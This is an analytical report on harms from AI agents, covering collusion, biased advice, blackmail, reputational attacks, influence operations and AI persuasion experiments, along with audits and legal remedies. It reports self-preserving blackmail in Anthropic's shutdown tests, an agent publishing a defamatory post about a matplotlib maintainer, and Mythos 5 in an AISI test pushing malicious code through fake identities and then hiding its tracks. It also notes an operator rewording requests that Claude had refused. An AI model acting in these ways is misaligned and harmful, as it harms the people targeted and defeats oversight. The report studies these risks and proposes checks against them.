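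The obvious criticism is that the researchers built the scenario to produce blackmail. They gave the agent both a motive and the means, and left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown, as Anthropic acknowledged. The 96% blackmail rate therefore applies only when several unlikely conditions occur together. If one in 100,000 office agents ever met those conditions, about one in 100,000 would resort to blackmail.

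It is also unclear how the models interpreted the test. In a separate version, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This could mean that tests understate misconduct in real offices. But the two groups of runs may differ in other ways, and what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what caused its behaviour.

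A third criticism concerns anthropomorphic language. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes passages in which Anthropic compares the models to an "insider threat" and attributes their conduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that research on AI scheming relies too much on striking anecdotes and on descriptions of what models supposedly want.

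The result still matters because a threatening email can harm a firm whatever produced it, and the tests showed that the models' safety training did not reliably prevent one. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no real cases. That statement is well over a year old, and the percentages come from models that developers have since replaced, so neither is a good basis for estimating how often current agents would make such threats.

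### Biased advice

An agent's biased advice can do more damage than a threat because people may not notice the bias. Suppose a ministry spends $2 billion a year on contracts and uses an agent to summarise the bids. The agent slightly overstates one supplier's strengths, and that supplier wins an extra 10% of the spending at prices 5% above the best alternative. The ministry loses about $10 million a year, although each summary looks reasonable by itself.

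The bias could come from a supplier that hides instructions in its bid, which would be misuse, or from a developer with a commercial interest in one of the products. A model could also learn to agree with whoever is asking. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. A manager who consults such a model about a bad acquisition would get encouragement rather than the objection he needs, and might mistake that for independent support.

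In 2024, Anthropic tested deliberate bias by asking people to make a fictional business decision with help from models instructed to steer them towards the wrong choice. The model that pushed hardest changed more decisions but also made people more suspicious. Real bias would probably be harder to spot if it were weaker and spread over hundreds of decisions.

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 considered, among other dangers, whether a model might distort decisions inside a major government. It rated the overall risk of sabotage very low but not negligible, partly because Anthropic had found no sign of a consistent hidden goal. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the rating concerns harm that arises from the model's own goals, so it is little evidence that the risk from flattery or from instructions hidden in a bid is low.

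In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work. A reader could catch those errors by looking up the sources, but a recommendation biased towards one supplier may cite only genuine sources.

### Who is answerable

In most cases, the business that uses an agent is the first to be held responsible for its misconduct. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive selling, and the regulator does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.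 Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Learned collusion is harder to prosecute because US law against price-fixing requires an agreement, and programs that respond to each other's prices may never make one. Calvano and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2020. The $2.15 price floor would be easier to prosecute because one agent proposed it and the others accepted. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as warning companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," but courts would still have to decide whether an agreement between agents binds their owners.

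The case is clearer when competitors share data through one supplier. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, over its use of private information from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in 2025 would limit RealPage's use of current private data. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion when agents had unequal data, which supports the department's theory that shared information helps sellers coordinate.

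A prosecution for blackmail, like one for theft, would have to prove a guilty state of mind. The victim might have more success suing the firm for failing to supervise its agent. The firm could then try to recover any damages it paid from the developer, but supply contracts often cap the developer's liability.

### Checks an ordinary auditor could make

An auditor can test a model's conduct without understanding how it works inside. For a pricing agent, the most useful check is to copy the system, feed the copy a false price cut by a competitor and watch the next 20 or so prices it sets. Matching the cut once is normal competition. Several rounds of low prices followed by a slow return to the old level resemble the punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. The auditor can then hide competitors' prices and see whether the agent's own price falls. Hiding them permanently would hurt honest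 firms, which need to know when a competitor holds a sale.

The copy has to match the real system closely. Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model could compete or keep prices high depending on what history it received and how often it set prices, so checking the instructions and the model's name is not enough. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may also need to examine the agent's written reasoning. A keyword search would be a poor way to do this, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected from their agents' plans, or one in 370, mentioned a price war.

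The auditor can compare a random sample of product descriptions with the manufacturers' specifications. A small sample will reveal common errors but not a small change in how often errors occur. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like Qwen's, from 0.91% to 1.43%, the auditor would need about 6,700 descriptions from before the change and the same number from after it. Software can do the initial check against the specifications, and a person can review the descriptions it flags.

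Negotiations and refunds leave records that an auditor can check. If an agent told a supplier about a cheaper quote, the auditor can ask to see the quote. The auditor can also compare the refunds promised in messages with those paid from the bank account. To test an agent's advice on choosing suppliers, the auditor can submit the same bids twice with the suppliers' names swapped. The agent is biased if its recommendation depends on the name instead of the price and quality. This test won't expose a bias towards a feature that only one supplier offers, so someone should also compare past recommendations with how the contracts turned out.

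For confidential messages, the auditor should start with the agent's permissions. An agent that schedules meetings doesn't need to read a director's personal correspondence, and it can't threaten to reveal an affair it has never read about. If its job requires access to private mail, the firm can require a person to approve any message that leaves the company. That wouldn't stop a threat sent to someone inside the company, so the firm also needs a log that the agent can't alter and a way for staff to report a message without going through the agent.

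## Damage to the reputation of people and organisations

An agent that threatens to reveal a secret, as in the blackmail tests, has power over its victim only because other people would think worse of him. Their lower opinion does practical damage when one of them can withhold something, such as a sale, a loan, a job or a licence. For example, a bakery would lose no money if ten thousand people who would never have shopped there believed that it poisons its customers, but it could close if one bank manager believed that it was hiding debts and refused it a loan.

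Khan and Prithula list defamation and lost social standing among harms to individuals, along with identity theft, but put a company's lost reputation under economic harm. This division makes sense because a company that loses its reputation usually loses money eventually, while a person may not. They also count the dead as possible victims, although US law generally doesn't allow anyone to sue for defamation of a dead person.

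### Four routes, and who has to believe

Someone can lose their job over a fabricated recording or document if their employer believes it or can't rule it out. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the head of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school district put him on leave, and he received threats. Police concluded that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI, and in 2025 the athletic director took a plea deal with a four-month jail sentence. A company's reputation might suffer if a lender sees forged accounts or a regulator receives a forged safety report. A regulator can demand the originals, so it should be fooled for less time than customers, who rarely check.

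A false statement in a chatbot's answer or a search summary can damage a reputation even if nobody intends harm. The damage comes through people who look up a name before making a decision, such as customers and employers. Suppose 1,000 people a month look up a builder, 5% of them see a summary with a false claim about a lawsuit, and a fifth of those choose another builder. The builder loses ten customers a month and may never learn why, because each of them saw the claim in private.

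Invented accusers do damage through their number, but only if readers believe they are real and independent of one another. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee bullies colleagues, and each independent complaint doubles the odds. Five complaints raise the chance to about 24%. If one person wrote all five, only the first should count, and the chance is about 2%. Attackers can use the same method to sway public opinion, but to damage one person's standing they may need to convince only that person's manager, or the moderator who decides whether to suspend that person's account.

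Attackers can also damage a reputation without forgery, by releasing true but private material. In 2014 hackers released a huge quantity of internal email from Sony Pictures, and the studio's co-chair, whose embarrassing messages were among them, lost her post within months. Such an attack works only if the audience believes the released messages are typical of the person, which may be false even if every message is genuine. AI mainly helps attackers search the material, as in the test on Enron's email. The victim can respond by publishing the surrounding messages, but this exposes more private material.

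### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) describes, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library, in response to an issue labelled as a good first task. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, software for running agents with little supervision. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

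The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the fullest account of the operator's instructions. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Once the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six days after the post appeared.

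The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. So even an honest operator could not say exactly which instructions the agent had when it wrote the post.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are the victim's own estimates, though he gives evidence for each. The attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was doing the posting. The operator could still have sent a short message telling the agent to retaliate, and Shambaugh had no log of messages between the two.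 The case is an unsanctioned action if the agent acted without direction, and misuse if the operator ordered or approved the attack.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. These comments were not a random sample, and the commenters were mainly strangers with little power to deny him anything. He reported no lost job or income, but he spent hours that day writing a rebuttal, which he said had worked "for now". He thought he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents behaved. A target who believed an obsessive human had written the post might also have feared for their safety.

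The agent did not get its code accepted either. The maintainers had reserved the task for human beginners, and later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile.

### Invented supporters in a security test

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried the third route on a real maintainer, using invented people to win approval for its code. AISI had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

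Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions also mistakenly put the intended route off limits for Mythos 5, which made the task very hard or even impossible within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' conduct, because AISI saw similar conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

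In the worst run, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found a project that it believed supplied the machine's software, although the developers had no connection with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

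The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, and its report describes no damage to the maintainer's reputation. The case is evidence that an agent can invent a crowd of supporters unprompted. It is only indirect evidence of a danger to reputation, because the agent could have used the same crowd to accuse the maintainer of something. The maintainer could also read the code himself, however many supporters it seemed to have, whereas an employer who receives a dozen complaints about a member of staff has nothing comparable to inspect.

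Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs restarted from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. These replays are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often an agent would do this in ordinary work because they all start partway through a run that went wrong.

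In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. In October, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, which examined how far the model's failure to respect limits had contributed. According to Kumari, AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on after learning that its targets were real and acknowledging that it might harm them, and that it frequently still reasoned as if they were simulated.

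### Defamation claims over AI output

Shambaugh would have had trouble suing anyone, because the operator was anonymous. If a company's chatbot maligns someone, that person knows whom to sue. In the United States, they generally have to prove that the statement was false, that it reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that it caused a loss. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A model has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the parties argue about what the company's staff knew.

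In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly said that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT made mistakes, and he soon found that the claim was false. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no loss. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

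Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case that it suffered a loss. It sued Google in 2025 because search summaries had said that the state's attorney general was suing the company, when he had sued other solar businesses. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it wants at least $110 million. The outcome depends on whether Google was at fault and how many of the cancellations the summaries caused. In late 2025 the case was in Minnesota's state courts, which had not decided whether Google was liable.

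Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol and kept making false claims after he had complained. He relied on having notified Meta, since a company that ignores a complaint can hardly say that it didn't know. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI, so no court ruled on the argument. He then sued Google over false claims, including accusations of sexual assault. Google asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing that he had used developer tools to provoke the errors and had not identified anybody who was misled.

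The hardest question in these cases is how far a warning label should protect the company. If a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" is enough, a victim gets nothing, however many readers ignore the notice. If no notice is ever enough, a company that answers billions of questions may refuse to discuss living people, including politicians whose records voters need to know. A sensible middle position would give more weight to a specific complaint than to a general warning, because the company can act on an error that someone has pointed out. It would also treat a search summary that people read to choose a builder more strictly than a chatbot that someone is deliberately trying to push into a mistake.

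### What an event study can measure

For a company with traded shares, economists estimate the loss with an event study, which compares the share price with the path it would probably have taken without the news. The difference on day $t$ is the abnormal return:

$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_t$ is the return on the share and $R_{m,t}$ is the return on the market. The researcher estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from an earlier period without unusual news. A $\beta$ of 1.2 means the share usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%.

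Suppose a fake recording of a chief executive spreads on Monday, and the company disproves it on Tuesday. The company is worth $10 billion, its $\alpha$ is zero and its $\beta$ is 1.2.

| Day | Market | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.0% | −1.2% | −5.2% | −4.0% |
| Tuesday | +0.5% | +0.6% | +3.6% | +3.0% |

Monday's abnormal return is a loss of about 4%, or $400 million, but over the two days the loss is only about 1%, or $100 million. How likely these losses are to be chance depends on how much the share moves in an ordinary week. If its daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5%, Monday's fall is 2.7 standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. The standard deviation over two days is about 2.1%, so a combined fall of 1% is well within the normal range. The returns are therefore enough to detect the shock, but not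 to establish whether any damage lasted.

The fall also includes expected fines and legal costs, which researchers have to subtract to isolate the reputational loss. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin did this in 2008 for US companies that regulators had caught falsifying their accounts, and found that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties combined. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo later studied financial firms punished by British regulators. They found that reputational losses were about nine times the fines where the firm had wronged its customers or investors, and negligible where it had wronged outsiders. That fits the bakery example, since outsiders have less to withhold. But these firms had misbehaved, so the multiples shouldn't be applied to a false accusation, which a firm may be able to disprove.

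A charity has no share price, so the nearest measure of damage to its reputation is its donations, which are noisy. Suppose a charity receives $200,000 in a typical month, with a standard deviation of $40,000, and a slander cuts this by 10%. That $20,000 drop is half a standard deviation, so it would take about 16 months of lower donations for the average fall to reach twice its standard error. By then, a recession or a change of director could explain the fall equally well. Comparing the charity with similar ones helps, as does asking lapsed donors why they stopped.

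Damage to a private person's reputation is often impossible to quantify. An employer who finds an accusation online can drop an application without leaving a record, and nobody can observe the career the applicant would otherwise have had. Defamation law partly accounts for this by letting courts presume harm from some kinds of accusation, such as an accusation of a serious crime. An assessor can still record withdrawn job offers, the time spent on a rebuttal and whether the claim still appears in searches for the person's name.

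### Corrections and the liar's dividend

Corrections work better than is commonly thought. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and some of the effect remained more than two weeks later. A 2020 review of 32 studies by Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections generally do not completely remove a false claim's influence, although the remaining influence was small on average.

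The effect that remains after a correction may matter more for reputation than for other beliefs. In Emily Thorson's experiments, published in 2016, people read a false accusation against a politician, immediately followed by a correction. Many accepted the correction but still rated the politician lower than people who had never read the accusation did. Similarly, a customer with a dozen other builders to choose from might avoid a builder out of vague unease, without believing anything false.

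Readers saw the correction in all these experiments, but real victims often can't ensure that. A badly worded correction can also do harm. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article containing quotations that AI had invented and attributed to him. It withdrew the article and apologised, but he complained that the vague notice had already led some people to doubt that the attack had happened.

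People can also dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit to wrongdoers the "liar's dividend". To gain it, a guilty person only has to point out that forgery is easy. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driving software might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered him to answer questions about the statements under oath.

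Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When people had read about a scandal, politicians who falsely called it misinformation gained support compared with those who said nothing, but the denial did not help when people had seen the scandal on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before ordinary people could make convincing video with AI, so video's protection may well have weakened.

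Cameras and editing software can attach a signed record of where a file came from, which would help an honest company or official prove that a recording is genuine. It would help a whistleblower less, because most leaked recordings carry no such record, and a record could lead the employer to the person who made the recording.

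## Splitting coalitions and shifting public opinion

A damaged reputation harms people when others refuse to hire them or do business with them. A coalition can be harmed in a similar way when its members stop cooperating. They may do this just because they no longer expect one another to stay, even if they all still want the coalition to succeed.

### Why a coalition can fail although nobody's interests change

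Suppose five countries impose sanctions on a sixth. If all five keep the sanctions up, the sixth country gives in and each of the five gains $b$. If any country drops out, the sanctions fail and each country that kept them up loses trade worth $c$. A country that drops out neither gains nor loses anything.

Let $P$ be the chance, as one member sees it, that all the others will stay. That member does better by staying if

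$$P\,b - (1-P)\,c \ge 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad P \ge \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If $b$ and $c$ are equal, the member has to be at least 50% sure that everyone else will stay. In a coalition of $n$ members, if each partner independently has a chance $q$ of staying, the chance that they all stay is $P = q^{\,n-1}$. If the member thinks each of four partners is 90% likely to stay, $P$ is 0.66 and the member stays. At 80%, $P$ is only 0.41 and the member leaves. The other four can make the same calculation, so the coalition breaks up even though $b$ and $c$ have not changed.

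The table shows how much a member must trust each partner before it will stay in the coalition. Members need more trust when the coalition is large or when they have a lot to lose from being left alone.

| Members | Gain is three times the loss | Gain equals the loss | Loss is three times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 71% | 87% |
| 5 | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| 20 | 93% | 96% | 98% |

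These figures assume that partners decide independently. If the other four countries always followed one leader, 80% trust in the leader would mean an 80% chance that all four stay, and the coalition would hold. Real allies probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Linked decisions also have a drawback, because anyone who doubts the leader will also doubt the rest.

The model also makes the strict assumption that the sanctions fail if even one country leaves. If they worked with any four of the five countries, a member that gave each partner an 80% chance of staying would estimate an 82% chance of success and stay.

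### Four ways to break a coalition

An attacker can send a false signal about one partner's intentions. Suppose a member that trusts each partner at 90% sees a leaked memo in which one of them plans to lift its sanctions. If the member thinks such a memo is five times as likely to appear when the partner is planning to leave, its trust in that partner falls to 64%. $P$ falls to 0.47, and the member leaves. The call-back that stops a forged payment instruction is less useful here, because a loyal partner and one about to leave would both deny having written the memo.

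A side deal gives one member a direct reason to leave. At 90% trust, staying is worth about 0.31$b$ on average, so a member will leave for a deal worth more than that. The other four members' interests don't change, but they leave too because they expect the coalition to fail.

Political scientists call the deliberate splitting of an opposing alliance a wedge strategy. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford, 2011) describes how states do this through "selective accommodation", making concessions to some opponents and not others. Germany accommodated the Soviet Union in 1939, which ended British and French hopes of an alliance with Moscow. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy entered the war on Germany's side in 1940.

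Crawford (2022) argues in *The Power to Divide* that wedge strategies work best when the divider credibly accommodates its enemy's allies. AI adds little to a credible offer, because it can't supply the territory or trade that makes the offer worth taking. CNA's *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022), an event summary from an American defence research organisation, raises the further problem that real concessions may worry the divider's own allies, who might not agree on who the main enemy is. A forged offer avoids both difficulties. If four members of a coalition see convincing evidence that the fifth is negotiating a private deal, they will trust it less even if nobody made an offer.

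Fake grassroots pressure can affect how much political damage a government expects at home if it stays in the coalition. If ministers believe that thousands of voters are furious about the sanctions, they may add the expected loss of votes to $c$. Doubling $c$ raises the required $P$ to 0.67, so even 90% trust in each partner is slightly too little. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used invented personas of US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. Ministers can check such pressure against polls of randomly selected people.

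Feigned consensus makes every member doubt every partner a little. An attacker who targets a single partner has to lower trust in it from 90% to below 69%. Lowering trust in all four partners to just below 84% has the same effect, and a general impression that "everyone is giving up on this" might do that without any claim specific enough to disprove.

### Malicious AI swarms

Faking consensus used to require many people or crude software that posted the same text from many accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to fake it better. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a common goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to reactions as they arrive, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

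Such a swarm could post the same opinion in many separate communities, in each one's own style, and have its accounts approve of one another's posts. Readers who follow their peers would see what looks like agreement among people with nothing in common. The varied wording also defeats older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms could keep communities apart by telling each a different story, which would make coalitions harder to form.

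They present these harms as conditional. Their paper argues about where the technology could lead and does not measure a swarm's effect on a real group. They also mention developments that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on outlets they can hold to account.

Swarms probably threaten loose coalitions more than tight ones. Five governments can phone each other, and their diplomats meet regularly. Workers on strike or customers boycotting a shop mostly don't know one another, so they judge whether others are holding out by what they see around them, often online.

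Members can strengthen a coalition without detecting any fakes. If they promise to compensate anyone left alone, $c$ falls. Cutting $c$ to a third of $b$ lowers the trust that five members need from 84% to 71%. They can also set terms that let the coalition survive one departure, though it will then have to manage without everyone's full contribution.

### How well AI persuades people

An attacker has less need to fake public pressure if AI can change what real people think. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it can in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes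 on average.

Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's opinions about 8.3 points more than a control group. Models instructed to use facts and evidence shifted them 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which somewhat reduces the concern about AI that knows each voter's weaknesses. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so results from these chats overstate the effect of a fake post or article.

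In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They randomly assigned each person to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral chat. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The debaters among the human persuaders, who included four world champions, chose these questions themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

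| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This only narrowed the gap. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

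The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Whether the claims were true made little difference. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims the partner had made, and in the 2025 experiments, a model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one told to use real information. An attacker doesn't need to lie to persuade people, but loses little by lying when the truth doesn't suit him.

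The typed persuasion contest was somewhat unfair to humans. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing, as a campaign worker with a good script could. They were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and a coalition partner of twenty years might do much better than a champion debater.

### From opinions to actions

A coalition usually breaks when a member acts, for example by voting against a treaty or lifting a sanction, so effects on behaviour matter more than effects on ratings. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, they increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI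 increased it by about 21p. The money was real, but part of an unexpected £1 is very easy to give up.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

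Invented pressure is harder to identify when the people signing petitions are real. Suppose 20% of voters have always disliked their country's sanctions but never acted on it. If AI persuades many of them to sign petitions, ministers and partner governments could mistake a newly active minority for a change in public opinion. The campaign might still be legitimate, since persuading people to sign a petition is ordinary politics. An assessor would need evidence of deception, such as a hidden foreign sponsor, before treating it as an attack.

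### How long the effects last, and who was listening

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. The later experiments had a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

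Timing would therefore matter a lot to an attacker. An effect that fades within months could still decide a referendum held the following week, and a country that has left an alliance may not be able to rejoin when its voters return to their earlier view. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

The participants had all chosen to take part in paid online studies. In 2025 they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations reasonably interesting. The researchers still doubted that many people would hold a long, fact-heavy political discussion with an AI in their own time. In the comparison with expert humans, nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The participants also came from the general public, and a minister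 with advisers and intelligence briefings may be much harder to persuade.

This limits what a mass campaign can achieve. As a rough calculation, suppose an attacker gets 1% of a country's adults to complete one of these conversations, and each person's view shifts by 13 points. The national average would shift by 0.13 points at first, and about 0.02 points of that would remain several months later. To shift the average by a full point even briefly, the attacker would need almost 8% of all adults to spend about a quarter of an hour each in conversation.

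### Reach and effect outside the laboratory

Older influence campaigns had trouble reaching new people. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, using employees who posed as Americans. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure. They argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. They are probably right about cost, but cheaper posts don't reach more readers by themselves.

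The best-known use of cloned speech in an American election came in January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, when robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told voters to "save" their vote for November. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues report in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that the calls reached an estimated 25,000 voters and displayed a local political official's number as the caller. The calls sent a false signal by making a leader appear to tell his own supporters that they needn't vote in the primary.

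Nobody seems to have measured how many people stayed home because of the calls. But Biden, a write-in candidate, won by more than 50,000 votes, so he would have won even if all 25,000 people who heard the message had been his supporters and none had voted. The same calls could matter in a contest decided by a few hundred votes, since 500 people would have stayed home if 2% of those who heard the message had obeyed it.

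AI developers have since published many cases from their own platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. It grades their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. Most of the content attracted little or no genuine engagement. For example, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but reached only Category Two.

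The operations with the widest genuine reach used state media. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for a radio station that broadcast daily. The station already had listeners, and finding an audience is much harder than producing articles. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four.

Two of the published cases involved messages aimed directly at coalitions. In Kenya, one operator had Claude write posts in batches of 50, some of which claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. This matches the feigned consensus in the model almost exactly, since a party that believes its partners are leaving has a reason to make its own arrangements. Anthropic found that the posts never spread beyond the operation's own network and placed the operation in Category One.

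The other case concerned America's alliances. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that produced posts accusing the United States of betraying its allies for profit. The operators requested content in English, Italian and Japanese, which let them address people in some allied countries in their own languages. OpenAI also placed this operation in Category One, and most of the posts received little or no engagement.

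Private impersonation may be a greater danger than either of these. Anthropic found an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, in which an AI agent took over the identity of a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style and then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. Someone could use the same method to make one member of a coalition doubt another. Anthropic gives no evidence that the contacts changed their behaviour.

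Developers' safeguards stop some of this work. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). But when Claude refused some requests from an election-manipulation business that targeted Malaysia, the operator reworded them and carried on. Attackers can also avoid these companies by using openly available models. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, researchers made a small model of this kind about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a system that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies.

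None of these experiments, papers and threat reports documents a case in which AI broke up a coalition or caused a partner to leave one. They contain only attempts, and evidence that AI can change opinions under favourable conditions. Such a case could still exist, because governments that fell out over a forged memo might never discover the forgery, and would have good reason to keep quiet if they did.

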